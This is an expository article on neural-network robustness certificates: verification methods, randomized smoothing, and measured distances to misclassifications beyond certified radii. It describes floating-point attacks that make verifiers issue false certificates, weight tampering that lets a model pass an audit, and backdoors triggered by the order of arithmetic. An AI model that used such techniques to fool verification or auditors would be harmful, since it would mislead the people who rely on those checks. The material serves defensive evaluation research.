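# Robustness certificates and the inputs just outside them: does verified behaviour degrade gracefully?

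## What does a robustness certificate promise, and for which inputs?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network keeps its prediction for every input in a stated region, usually a small ball around one input. Work on such proofs began after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test results change their answer under alterations too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two independent groups and describes how later defences resisted the known attacks and then fell to better ones. A certificate rules out both known and future attacks within its region, because the proof covers every possible alteration there. It doesn't cover inputs outside the region, which a system will also meet in use, so anyone who relies on a certificate has reason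 to ask whether the network gets worse gradually or abruptly just outside the region.

### Perturbations, margins and radii

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one class from a fixed list. For a neural network, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest.

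A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each input number. Its size can be measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the list, or by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. In two dimensions, the points within a given ℓ2 distance of an input fill a circle, and those within a given ℓ∞ distance fill a square. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels at once.

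*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a network F as locally robust at an input x, with bound ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Most certificates prove that a network has this property at a given input. Sometimes the developer fixes ε in advance, and it is called the declared bound. Other methods compute, for each input, the distance up to which they can prove robustness, called the certified radius.

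For example, suppose a classifier takes two input numbers and chooses between two classes, where class A scores 5x₁ + 12x₂ and class B always scores 9. At x = (2, 1), class A scores 22, so the prediction is A with a margin of 13. Moving x by a Euclidean distance of 1 changes A's score by at most 13 (the length of the vector (5, 12)), so the margin cannot reach zero before distance 13/13 = 1, which is the certified ℓ2 radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both numbers may fall by the same amount t, which lowers A's score by 17t, so the certified radius is 13/17, or about 0.76. The verified region is a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞, and neither contains the other.

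### Three ways to get a certificate

Real networks are not straight lines, and nobody can read the distance to the nearest error off their weights.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the task as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If that margin is positive, no input in the ball changes the class. An exact solver encodes the network as a system of constraints and finds this minimum. The problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero), so the running time can increase steeply as networks grow. Bound propagation computes bounds on the output instead of the exact minimum, by pushing upper and lower bounds on the input through the network layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) works through a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1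 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU turns that into 0 to 2, and the output therefore lies between 0 and 2, which proves that it is never negative. This interval version needs the least computation of any incomplete verifier, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), but its bounds loosen quickly with depth. Current tools combine the two approaches. α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), propagates linear bounds and, where these are too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each case again. The contest's problems included a network of 138 million parameters, though many of the others had under a million.

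Lipschitz bounds use the class scores instead. A Lipschitz constant L is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, then, as Brau and colleagues set out, the margin divided by L√2 is a certified radius. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises. Given L, computing the radius takes a single pass through the network and no solver. But the values of L that can be computed quickly for an ordinary network are far too large, so researchers design networks whose L stays at or below 1. In the two-input example, the margin and L are both 13, so the formula gives 13/(13√2), about 0.71, although the prediction holds out to distance 1.

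Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that a certificate comes easily. Start from any base classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and let the smoothed classifier g return the class that f gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g keeps its prediction for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here pA is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x (or a lower bound on that probability), and pB is the same for the runner-up (or an upper bound). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. If pA rises to 0.99 and pB falls to 0.01, R grows to 1.16. No larger radius can be certified from those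 probabilities alone. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input and accepted a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was wrong. The certificate applies only to the vote g, not to the underlying network f.

### Sound, complete, and certified accuracy

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if no input within it gets a different prediction, and complete if every larger ball contains an input that does. Similarly, a verifier that checks a fixed ε is complete if a counterexample exists whenever it fails to certify. A certificate has to be sound, and the scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. But the proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round, and Jin and colleagues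 used rounding errors to find changed predictions inside computed radii. The 2026 contest tightened its rules for checking counterexamples, though Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a counterexample extremely close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details of the run.

Completeness matters more for inputs outside the region. If a certification method is incomplete, the edge of the verified region may mark only the limit of the proof. In smoothing, for example, if f returned the same class for every input, the true radius would be infinite, but with 100,000 samples and the 0.1% error rate, the formula would give a radius slightly below 4σ. Faster algorithms can't be relied on to close the gap. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

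In a starker example from 2025, Mao and colleagues trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), without trying to make it easy to verify. Under strong attacks at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, it classified 98.97% of test digits correctly. The verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. The certified figure of roughly zero does not measure how fragile the network is, although the attacks may well have missed errors near some of the digits.

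That figure is a certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a method proves that the prediction stays the same within ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best certified accuracy in Mao and colleagues' benchmark was 64.4% at an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 and about 35% at 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training classified 91.3% correctly, but with no guarantee. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 in 2019. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 22.4% at the same radius with a Lipschitz network of two billion parameters, 8 percentage points more than earlier Lipschitz models. Its proof is deterministic, whereas a smoothing certificate holds with very high probability.

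### Verified region, declared domain, real inputs

The verified region, the declared domain and the distribution of real inputs are easy to confuse. The verified region is the set of inputs that the certificates cover. The declared domain is the set for which the developer claims the system works. The distribution of real inputs describes which inputs occur in use and how often.

Road signs show how much the verified region, the declared domain and the real inputs can differ. One group of networks at VNN-COMP was trained on German signs in 43 classes, and their developers also tested them on Belgian and Chinese photographs. Suppose the developer of such a network declares its domain to be German road signs in daylight, and certifies it at 8/255 around each test photograph. The verified region is then a set of tiny balls, one around each photograph. Shifting a photograph sideways by a single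 pixel changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels, so the shifted image lies outside the ball even though it is still in the declared domain. If the network is then used in Belgium, the real inputs fall outside the declared domain too, and only 23 of the 62 classes in the Belgian set match a German one.

For systems with few inputs, verification can cover something closer to the whole input domain. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, recast so that it takes four numbers: the sideways position, the heading error, and two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can check that the steering output stays within a stated band over whole ranges of these numbers. However, the numbers reach the controller through a network that generates camera images, so the proof covers only the images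 that network can produce. It does not cover a wet taxiway if the network cannot generate one. Even this limited coverage is not possible for ordinary photographs, because nobody can write "daylight road signs" as a list of pixel ranges.

Certifying more points doesn't solve the problem either. Leino and colleagues point out that no classifier can be locally robust everywhere unless it is degenerate, because some inputs must lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. Their networks have an extra output for abstaining when the proof fails. A developer can run such a check on each new input, and an input that passes gets its own certified ball. That ball still covers only the input's neighbours, however strange the input is.

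Certified accuracy describes a classifier's behaviour in balls around test points. It is also a fair estimate of how often a new input will be both correctly classified and certifiable, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test set. If the source changes, that estimate is no longer justified, although each proof remains valid.

A certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input, not that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that where a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, a stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit sign can have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy can exclude such cases because test images have labels, but inputs in use are unlabelled.

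### Three meanings of "graceful"

People who hope that a certified network "degrades gracefully" outside its verified region may mean any of three things. They may mean that the score margin shrinks slowly as the input moves away, that the closest misclassified input is well beyond the certified radius, or that average accuracy falls slowly over a stated range of perturbations larger than the bound.

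A model can have one of these without another. For example, a classifier might have 10,000 input numbers and two classes, with a margin of 1 at a correctly classified input x. The margin falls by 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance along one direction, and movement at right angles leaves it unchanged. The certified radius is therefore 1 and the nearest error is immediately beyond it, so measured by distance to the nearest error, the model does not degrade gracefully. Random noise of length 10, ten times the radius, typically moves the margin by only about 0.1, because in 10,000 dimensions hardly any of the noise points along the one direction that matters. The chance that it changes the prediction is negligible. Even at length 100, only about 16% of random perturbations flip the class. If every test input is like x, average accuracy under random noise declines gently over a range a hundred times the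 certified radius, even though every input has an error just outside that radius.

The rate at which the margin between class scores falls means little unless it is compared with the starting margin. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction, the nearest error and the average accuracy unchanged, but a margin that fell by 1 per unit of distance now falls by 1,000. A large starting margin also means little without the rate at which it falls. Brau and colleagues note that a standard network may start with a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and lose it within a far shorter distance.

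Random noise is also a lenient test. Fog or a new lens changes thousands of pixels together in a pattern, and we can't use theorems about random directions to determine whether that pattern lines up with the direction that most easily changes the model's prediction.

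## Does a certificate imply anything beyond its boundary?

A certificate on its own implies nothing about inputs outside its region, because two networks can agree on every input inside it and differ by any amount outside. Certification therefore does not by itself guarantee that the score, the distance to the nearest error or average accuracy will degrade gracefully.

### Two networks, one certificate

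Take a network with a single input x and the output

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(|x| − 1),

which predicts "positive" whenever f(x) is above 0. Suppose the declared bound is 1 around the input 0, so that the verified region is the interval from −1 to 1. Inside it |x| − 1 is never positive, the ReLU outputs zero, and f(x) is exactly 1 whatever k is. With k = 0 the network predicts "positive" for every number there is. With k = 1000 the score reaches 0 at |x| = 1.001, so the prediction flips a thousandth of a unit outside the region, and by |x| = 2 the score is −999.

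Both networks pass the same verification. The ReLU term can be written as ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1). For x between −1 and 1, both x − 1 and −x − 1 lie between −2 and 0, so both ReLUs output 0, and even plain interval propagation, the crudest verifier, proves that each network's output is exactly 1. Neither a stronger verifier nor more test points inside the region would distinguish the networks, because they have the same score at every point there.

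Networks like these are continuous, so the prediction can't flip right at the edge of the region if the margin there is positive. But continuity doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to the flip, which comes at |x| = 1 + 1/k, where k can be arbitrarily large. An upper limit on k would guarantee one, but that is a Lipschitz bound, which verification on [−1, 1] does not establish.

Nobody would deliberately train the network with k = 1000, but certified networks in general can take almost any continuous shape outside the verified region. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain, and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network for which interval propagation over any box of inputs gives the function's true range to within δ. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020)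 extended the result to a wider class of activation functions. So for any continuous curve that is flat across the verified region, whether it drops sharply, slopes gently or oscillates outside, some network has very nearly that shape, and interval propagation, the least computationally demanding verifier, can certify it inside the region.

Baader and colleagues prove that such networks exist but give no method for training them, and ordinary training may well favour functions that change more gradually. If certified models do behave well outside their certified regions, the reason must be how people built or trained them, and showing this requires an additional premise or measurements.

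### The same result for randomized smoothing

Smoothing might seem more likely to constrain predictions outside the certified ball, because its certificate depends on how the base classifier labels inputs far beyond it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so with σ = 0.5 a typical noisy copy lies about 28 units from the original in ℓ2 distance, while certified radii at that noise level are below 2.

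It does not constrain them enough for a guarantee. In their 2019 paper Cohen and colleagues proved, alongside the formula for the certified radius R, that for any perturbation longer than R there is some base classifier with the same class probabilities pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its prediction. (The theorem assumes that pA and pB add up to at most 1, as true class probabilities always do.)

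The proof is short when there are only two classes. Fix a perturbation δ. The certificate uses a single fact about f, namely that it returns class A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. At x + δ the vote takes place over a different cloud of noisy copies, shifted by δ. Now look for the classifier that has the required share pA at x and returns A as rarely as possible at x + δ. Such a classifier should return A at points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density grows steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst classifier is therefore linear. It returns A on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and B on the far side. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which picks out the most powerful test between two distributions.)

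For A to have a share of exactly pA at x, the flat boundary has to stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, which is R. At x + δ, the share of A is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and Φ is the normal distribution function. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius was 0.64. At distance 0.60 the worst classifier still gives A 53% of the vote, and at 0.70 it gives A 45%, so the prediction changes. Every other classifier with the same pA gives A at least as large a share. The same calculation thus proves that the prediction holds below R and that nobody can extend the guarantee beyond R without learning more about f.

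The theorem's proof constructs a linear classifier that fits the measured probabilities, but the deployed network is a different classifier and might keep its prediction far past R. The construction also depends on the perturbation δ. If the boundary is to the left of x, a leftward perturbation longer than R changes the prediction, but a rightward perturbation of any length does not. So the theorem doesn't show that even one classifier has errors just past R in every direction from x. Measurements are needed to find how far past R real smoothed networks keep their predictions.

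*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) defines the guarantee as a minimum over all classifiers that fit the observed probability. If the developer knows that the base classifier belongs to a narrower family, such as decision trees, the minimum is taken over fewer candidates, so it may rise but cannot fall. The certified region can then grow even though the deployed classifier has not changed.

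The simplest example uses uniform noise, which changes each input number by at most γ. The certified radius in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is γ(2p − 1), where p is the share of noisy copies assigned to the winning class. The radius therefore never exceeds γ, even when every noisy copy gets the same class. If one number in the original input x shifts by more than γ, over half of the new noisy copies fall outside the region that noisy copies of x can reach, and the votes observed at x place no restriction on the classifier f there.

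### Why a region ends where it does

What lies just outside a verified region depends on why the region ends. It may end at a real decision boundary, at the limit of a loose verifier, at a bound fixed in advance, or at a sampling limit.

Of these boundaries, only a real decision boundary lets us conclude anything definite about the inputs beyond it. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged at any noise level, and that their certified radius then equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. Some input just beyond the radius therefore gets a different prediction, so the nearest error lies just outside the certified region. This follows from the completeness of the method, not from the guarantee itself. It also doesn't establish how many directions lead to an error, so average accuracy may still decline slowly.

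When a verifier is loose, the prediction continues to hold for some distance beyond the certified region. Baader and colleagues illustrate this looseness with two different ReLU networks for the same function, which equals 1 below 0, equals 0 above 1, and falls in a straight line in between. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives the correct output range, 0 to 1, for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other. Because the two networks compute the same function, they also behave identically outside the region.

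A certificate can end well short of the first failure, as the k = 1000 network shows. Suppose the network's designer computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term can reach 1, but not both at once. Interval propagation bounds each term separately, so it bounds |x| by 2 instead of 1. This form of the network is therefore certified only out to 0.5005, although it doesn't fail before 1.001.

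Trained networks lose certificates in the same way. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) applied two verifiers to one MNIST network under ℓ∞ perturbations. A fast method based on linear constraints certified 14% of the inputs. A slower method based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds in principle but often failed to converge, certified 22%. Running the fast method first, then the slow one on the inputs still uncertified, brought the total to 36%. The paper's upper bound on the share of robust inputs was 48%. So at least 22% of the inputs were robust even though the fast method failed to certify them. For another 12%, neither verifier could establish whether the network was robust.

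A bound fixed in advance carries even less information. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists the answers a verifier can return about a declared bound: true, false or unknown. As Jin and colleagues point out, such a verifier never returns a radius, and finding the largest one it would accept requires calling it repeatedly with different values. When a benchmark reports certified accuracy at 8/255, the region around each certified image ends there because the benchmark's designers chose that number. The nearest error might be at 9/255 or at 80/255. The same applies to the networks with k = 0 and k = 1000, since both verifications stopped at a bound of 1 that was set beforehand.

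### The sampling limit

Smoothing certificates also end for a reason that comes purely from counting votes. Suppose that all n noisy copies of an input get class A. This does not prove that pA is 1. A classifier that returned A with probability p would also produce n votes out of n with probability pⁿ. With an allowed error rate of α, the lower confidence bound on pA is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, and so p = α^(1/n). Putting this value into the radius formula, with 1 − p as the bound for the runner-up, gives

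R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 samples, the lower bound on pA is at most about 0.99993, so no input can have a certified radius R larger than about 3.8σ.

This limit explains why the curves in published smoothing results end in a sudden drop. Cohen and colleagues plotted the share of test images that they could certify at each radius, and every curve declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero. At σ = 0.25, for instance, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, but with their 100,000 samples the formula allows no certificate beyond about 0.95. The drop comes from that limit, not from a failure of the model at 0.95. The images still certified just before the drop are the ones on which all the votes agreed, so they are the most stable under noise in the test set.

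Taking more samples raises the limit very slowly. By the same formula, a million samples would raise it from 3.8σ to about 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Ten times the samples would presumably take about ten times as many GPU-hours and add roughly half a σ to the radius.

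The number of samples can determine which of two models looks more robust. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers at σ = 1 on a test set with two equally common classes. One always returns the same class, so it is right half the time. The other is right on every input, with pA = 0.9. The comparison uses the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero.

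| Noisy copies per input | Always returns one class | Right everywhere, pA = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice while both classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 samples, the useless classifier always leads, and its average grows without limit. This is a toy case, but it shows why readers need to consider σ, n and α alongside a large certified radius from smoothing before they infer anything about inputs beyond that radius.

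### At the boundary itself

In the cases so far, the guarantee has held up to the edge of the region. In practice, the program that runs differs slightly from the mathematical object in the proof, so the guarantee can fail near the edge.

With smoothing, the proof covers the exact vote, but the deployed program samples the votes and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit this within the radius by finding a perturbation that leaves class A with barely more than half the vote. In the worst case above, A has 53% at distance 0.60, and a program that draws 100 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% error rate would almost always abstain instead of returning the certified class.

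Rounding is a more serious problem, because it can produce wrong answers. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so even the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in standard double precision can equal 0 or 1 depending on which operation is done first.

In a 2022 attack, Jin and colleagues moved each input by the full certified distance towards the nearest point on the decision boundary. They then searched thousands of floating-point neighbours of the resulting point for one that was classified differently but whose computed distance from the original input was still within the radius. Against linear classifiers that separate pairs of MNIST digits, this succeeded on up to 23% of the test images. Part of that success came from rounding in the distance calculation.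 When they counted only perturbations whose true length was certain to be within the radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

They also tested neural network verifiers by finding an adversarial image and then checking whether the verifier would certify a ball just large enough to contain it. An exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 such balls for a small, normally trained MNIST network. β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 for an even smaller one.

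Errors of this kind can be extremely small. For one MNIST image, the error in the computed radius was in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a little from every radius is not a sound fix, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. They could construct a linear classifier whose prediction changed even within R − 0.1. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation, worked for linear classifiers. On randomly generated ones, it cut the attack's success rate from around 50% to zero.

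Floating-point rounding can make a smoothing certificate's radius far too large. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that takes a single pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result exactly equals the original value. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this check essentially every time, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore gives different classes at 210/255 and 0, which are about 0.82 apart. Yet the smoothing formula certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255 with a deliberately simple, cautious bound on pA, and 1.9 with the standard bound. The theorem relies on noisy copies of neighbouring inputs being hard to tell apart, but this classifier can often distinguish them by the rounding in their last digits.

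They also proved that a classifier can get certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images even though its prediction changes within distance 1 of each image. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an audit on a known test set. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, however, their corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the standard one, with almost no extra computation.

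Later work found the same difference between ordinary and manipulated models. Szász and colleagues planted backdoors that flip a network's predictions when the hardware or software adds numbers in a particular order. Verifiers that model the network in real arithmetic can't detect such a backdoor, and every verifier the researchers tested was vulnerable.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier also uses a cautious Lipschitz bound that could in principle absorb some rounding. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three image models by crossing the decision boundary and then repeatedly halving the distance back towards the original image. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the bounds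 people use for these models (0.14 to 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm), an attack on the certified test images found no counterexamples. An attack can miss counterexamples, but for honestly trained networks of this kind, rounding appears to affect only the edge of the certified region, by an amount too small to matter.

Murray then tampered with the MNIST model's weights, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The altered model kept 98.33% test accuracy, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual bound of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a model of clothing images and 370 for a CIFAR-10 model,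 or 7.9% of the certificates issued for that model. Murray's own certifier prevents this by requiring a margin large enough to cover both the Lipschitz bound and the worst rounding error anywhere in the ball. It loses few certificates on most of the models tested, and more on CIFAR-10.

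## How far past the certified radius are the nearest misclassifications?

Rounding aside, a sound certificate rules out misclassifications inside its region but doesn't show how far outside it the nearest one lies. Researchers have to measure that distance separately for each network.

The nearest change of prediction can't be closer than the certified radius. It also can't be farther away than the closest adversarial example found, which is a slightly altered input that the network assigns to a different class. If a search finds no such example, there is no upper bound. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.5 and a search finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8. The nearest change then lies between 1 and 1.6 times the radius. Some studies report the ratio (1.6) and others the excess over the radius (60%). Both numbers shrink when someone develops a better search or a tighter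 certificate, even though the network stays the same.

### Exact distances for small networks

A complete solver can find the distance to the nearest misclassification if it is run repeatedly on balls of different sizes. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for an MNIST network with 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, the solver searched for the nearest input that the network put in that class, to a precision of 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it finished 38 of the 90 cases. The distance in those cases averaged 0.038, or nearly 10 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 0.042 for the adversarial examples found by a standard search.

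They repeated the test on a second copy of the network after adversarial training, which uses attacked images generated during training. The solver finished 81 cases, for which the exact distance averaged 0.193 and the distance found by the search averaged 0.211. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For those cases, then, the training had moved the errors outward rather than just making them harder to find.

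These averages overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind, which is the smallest of an image's nine distances. But the solver seems to have finished the easier, closer cases, which would pull the averages down. When Carlini and colleagues included the best distances from unfinished runs, the average for the ordinary network rose from 0.038 to 0.061.

Compared with the exact distances, the search overshot by about 12% on average, but in many cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target class. Restarting the search from random nearby points helped little. The distances found by search on larger networks, where nobody can compute the exact distance, are therefore probably somewhat too long as well.

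For bound propagation, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found that the exact distances to the nearest misclassifications in small networks were two to three times the certified radii.

Exact distances have remained scarce since then. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) expressed the minimum distance to a misclassification as a single optimisation problem. But in 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, and had reached that size only on networks whose training limited what they could represent. Verifiers have since handled larger networks, though many decide only whether a ball of fixed size contains a misclassification. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, speeds up this check by verifying inputs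 in groups.

### Distances for smoothed classifiers

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks, where we can only search for nearby misclassifications. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran such a search on their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They searched around each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, and found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

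At least 53% of those images therefore have an error between R and 2R, so the median distance to the nearest error is at most 2R. The 17% is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't show whether most of these images have no error within 1.5R or the search missed the errors.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, measured how far past the certified radius adversarial examples lay. They smoothed networks for three datasets at two noise levels and built a search that uses the certificates to find smaller perturbations. The excess in the table is the median across images for which the search succeeded.

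| Dataset | σ | Images with an error found | Median ℓ2 distance | Median excess over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 56% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 157% |

Leaving out the failures matters little for MNIST and CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, half of the 91% of CIFAR-10 images, or about 45% of all correctly classified ones, had an error within 1.56 times the certified radius. The omission matters a good deal on ImageNet, where the corresponding share is about 31% within 2.27 times the radius at σ = 0.5, and 26% within 2.57 times at σ = 1.0.

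The images on which the search failed are not necessarily free of errors. An older search, which Cullen and colleagues ran for comparison, succeeded on 82% and 91% of ImageNet images at the two noise levels, with median excesses of 211% and 188%. So most of these images do have an error somewhere, but nobody has shown how near it is. (Cullen and colleagues could afford to tune the older search on only 50 ImageNet images, so its distances may be longer than they need be.)

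A weak search can also make a network look much safer than it is. On MNIST at σ = 0.5, four searches each succeeded on at least 90% of the images, and their median excesses over the certified radius were 82%, 96%, 364% and 393%. Someone who saw only the last figure would conclude that errors lay at nearly five times the certified radius. Even the smallest of these distances is a slight overestimate, because Cullen and colleagues accepted an adversarial example only if the new class won the vote by a statistically clear margin, which it can't do right at the decision boundary.

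The excess also depends on the certificate. Cullen and colleagues found that it rose as the winning class's share of the vote fell, so images with small certified radii tended to have errors many radii away. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method intended to enlarge certified radii, and found median excesses from 2,308% to 12,654%. The distances to the adversarial examples had hardly changed. At σ = 1.0 the median was 1.38, against 1.26 for the network in the table. But the certified radii were about ten times smaller, which is odd for a method meant to enlarge them. This is a reason to look at absolute distances before concluding anything from a large ratio.

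Cullen and colleagues also tried their search on a small MNIST network certified by interval bound propagation, to see whether other kinds of certificate were exposed in the same way. It again outperformed the older search. However, they plotted success rates without stating a median excess, and they had not fully tuned either search. For bound propagation, the 2018 comparison with exact distances, which gave a factor of two to three, is therefore still more informative.

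### A regression example from 2026

Certificates also exist for networks that output a number. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, July 2026) certified a smoothed network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. A regression model has no classes, so Zhang and Frank counted an output as changed if it moved by more than 10 degrees. Their certificate uses the mean, variance and gradient of the output under noise, which give more information than a vote count.

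At σ = 0.5, the certified radius averaged 0.146 over 82 digits, while the distance at which a search first found a change of more than 10 degrees averaged 0.504. The ratio of that distance to the certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48, and was between 2 and 5 for most digits.

The test began with 100 digits. For 18 of them, the search reached its limit of 5.0 without finding a large enough change, and Zhang and Frank left them out. Including them would have raised the median. An imperfect search biases the result in the opposite direction. When it misses the worst perturbation at some distance, the procedure treats that distance as safe and moves outward, so the measured distance comes out too long. Zhang and Frank mistakenly write that an imperfect search could make it too short. The search may also have got stuck on some of the 18 excluded digits.

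For two of the digits the ratio was below 1 (the lowest was 0.39), which means the search found a forbidden change inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error. Their certificates hold with 95% confidence and rely on a large-sample approximation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' vote counts allow an exact confidence bound. A few errors inside the radius should be expected with a regression certificate of this kind.

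### Is "just past the radius" accurate?

Misclassifications lie just outside the certified radius for linear classifiers and in other cases where the certificate reaches the real decision boundary. For neural networks, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that errors commonly lie within two or three times the certified radius. The smallest typical distance in these studies is 1.56 times the radius, on CIFAR-10. If that search overshot the nearest errors by 12%, as the search in the 2017 exact test did on average, the median would be about 1.4 times the radius. This is a guess, because the 2017 test used a network with 20,000 weights, and a search on a large smoothed network could do better or worse.

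Even at twice the certified radius, the distances are small in absolute terms. An ℓ2 distance of 0.83 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by under 4 brightness levels. For an ImageNet image at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 1.14 spread the same way changes each value by less than one level.

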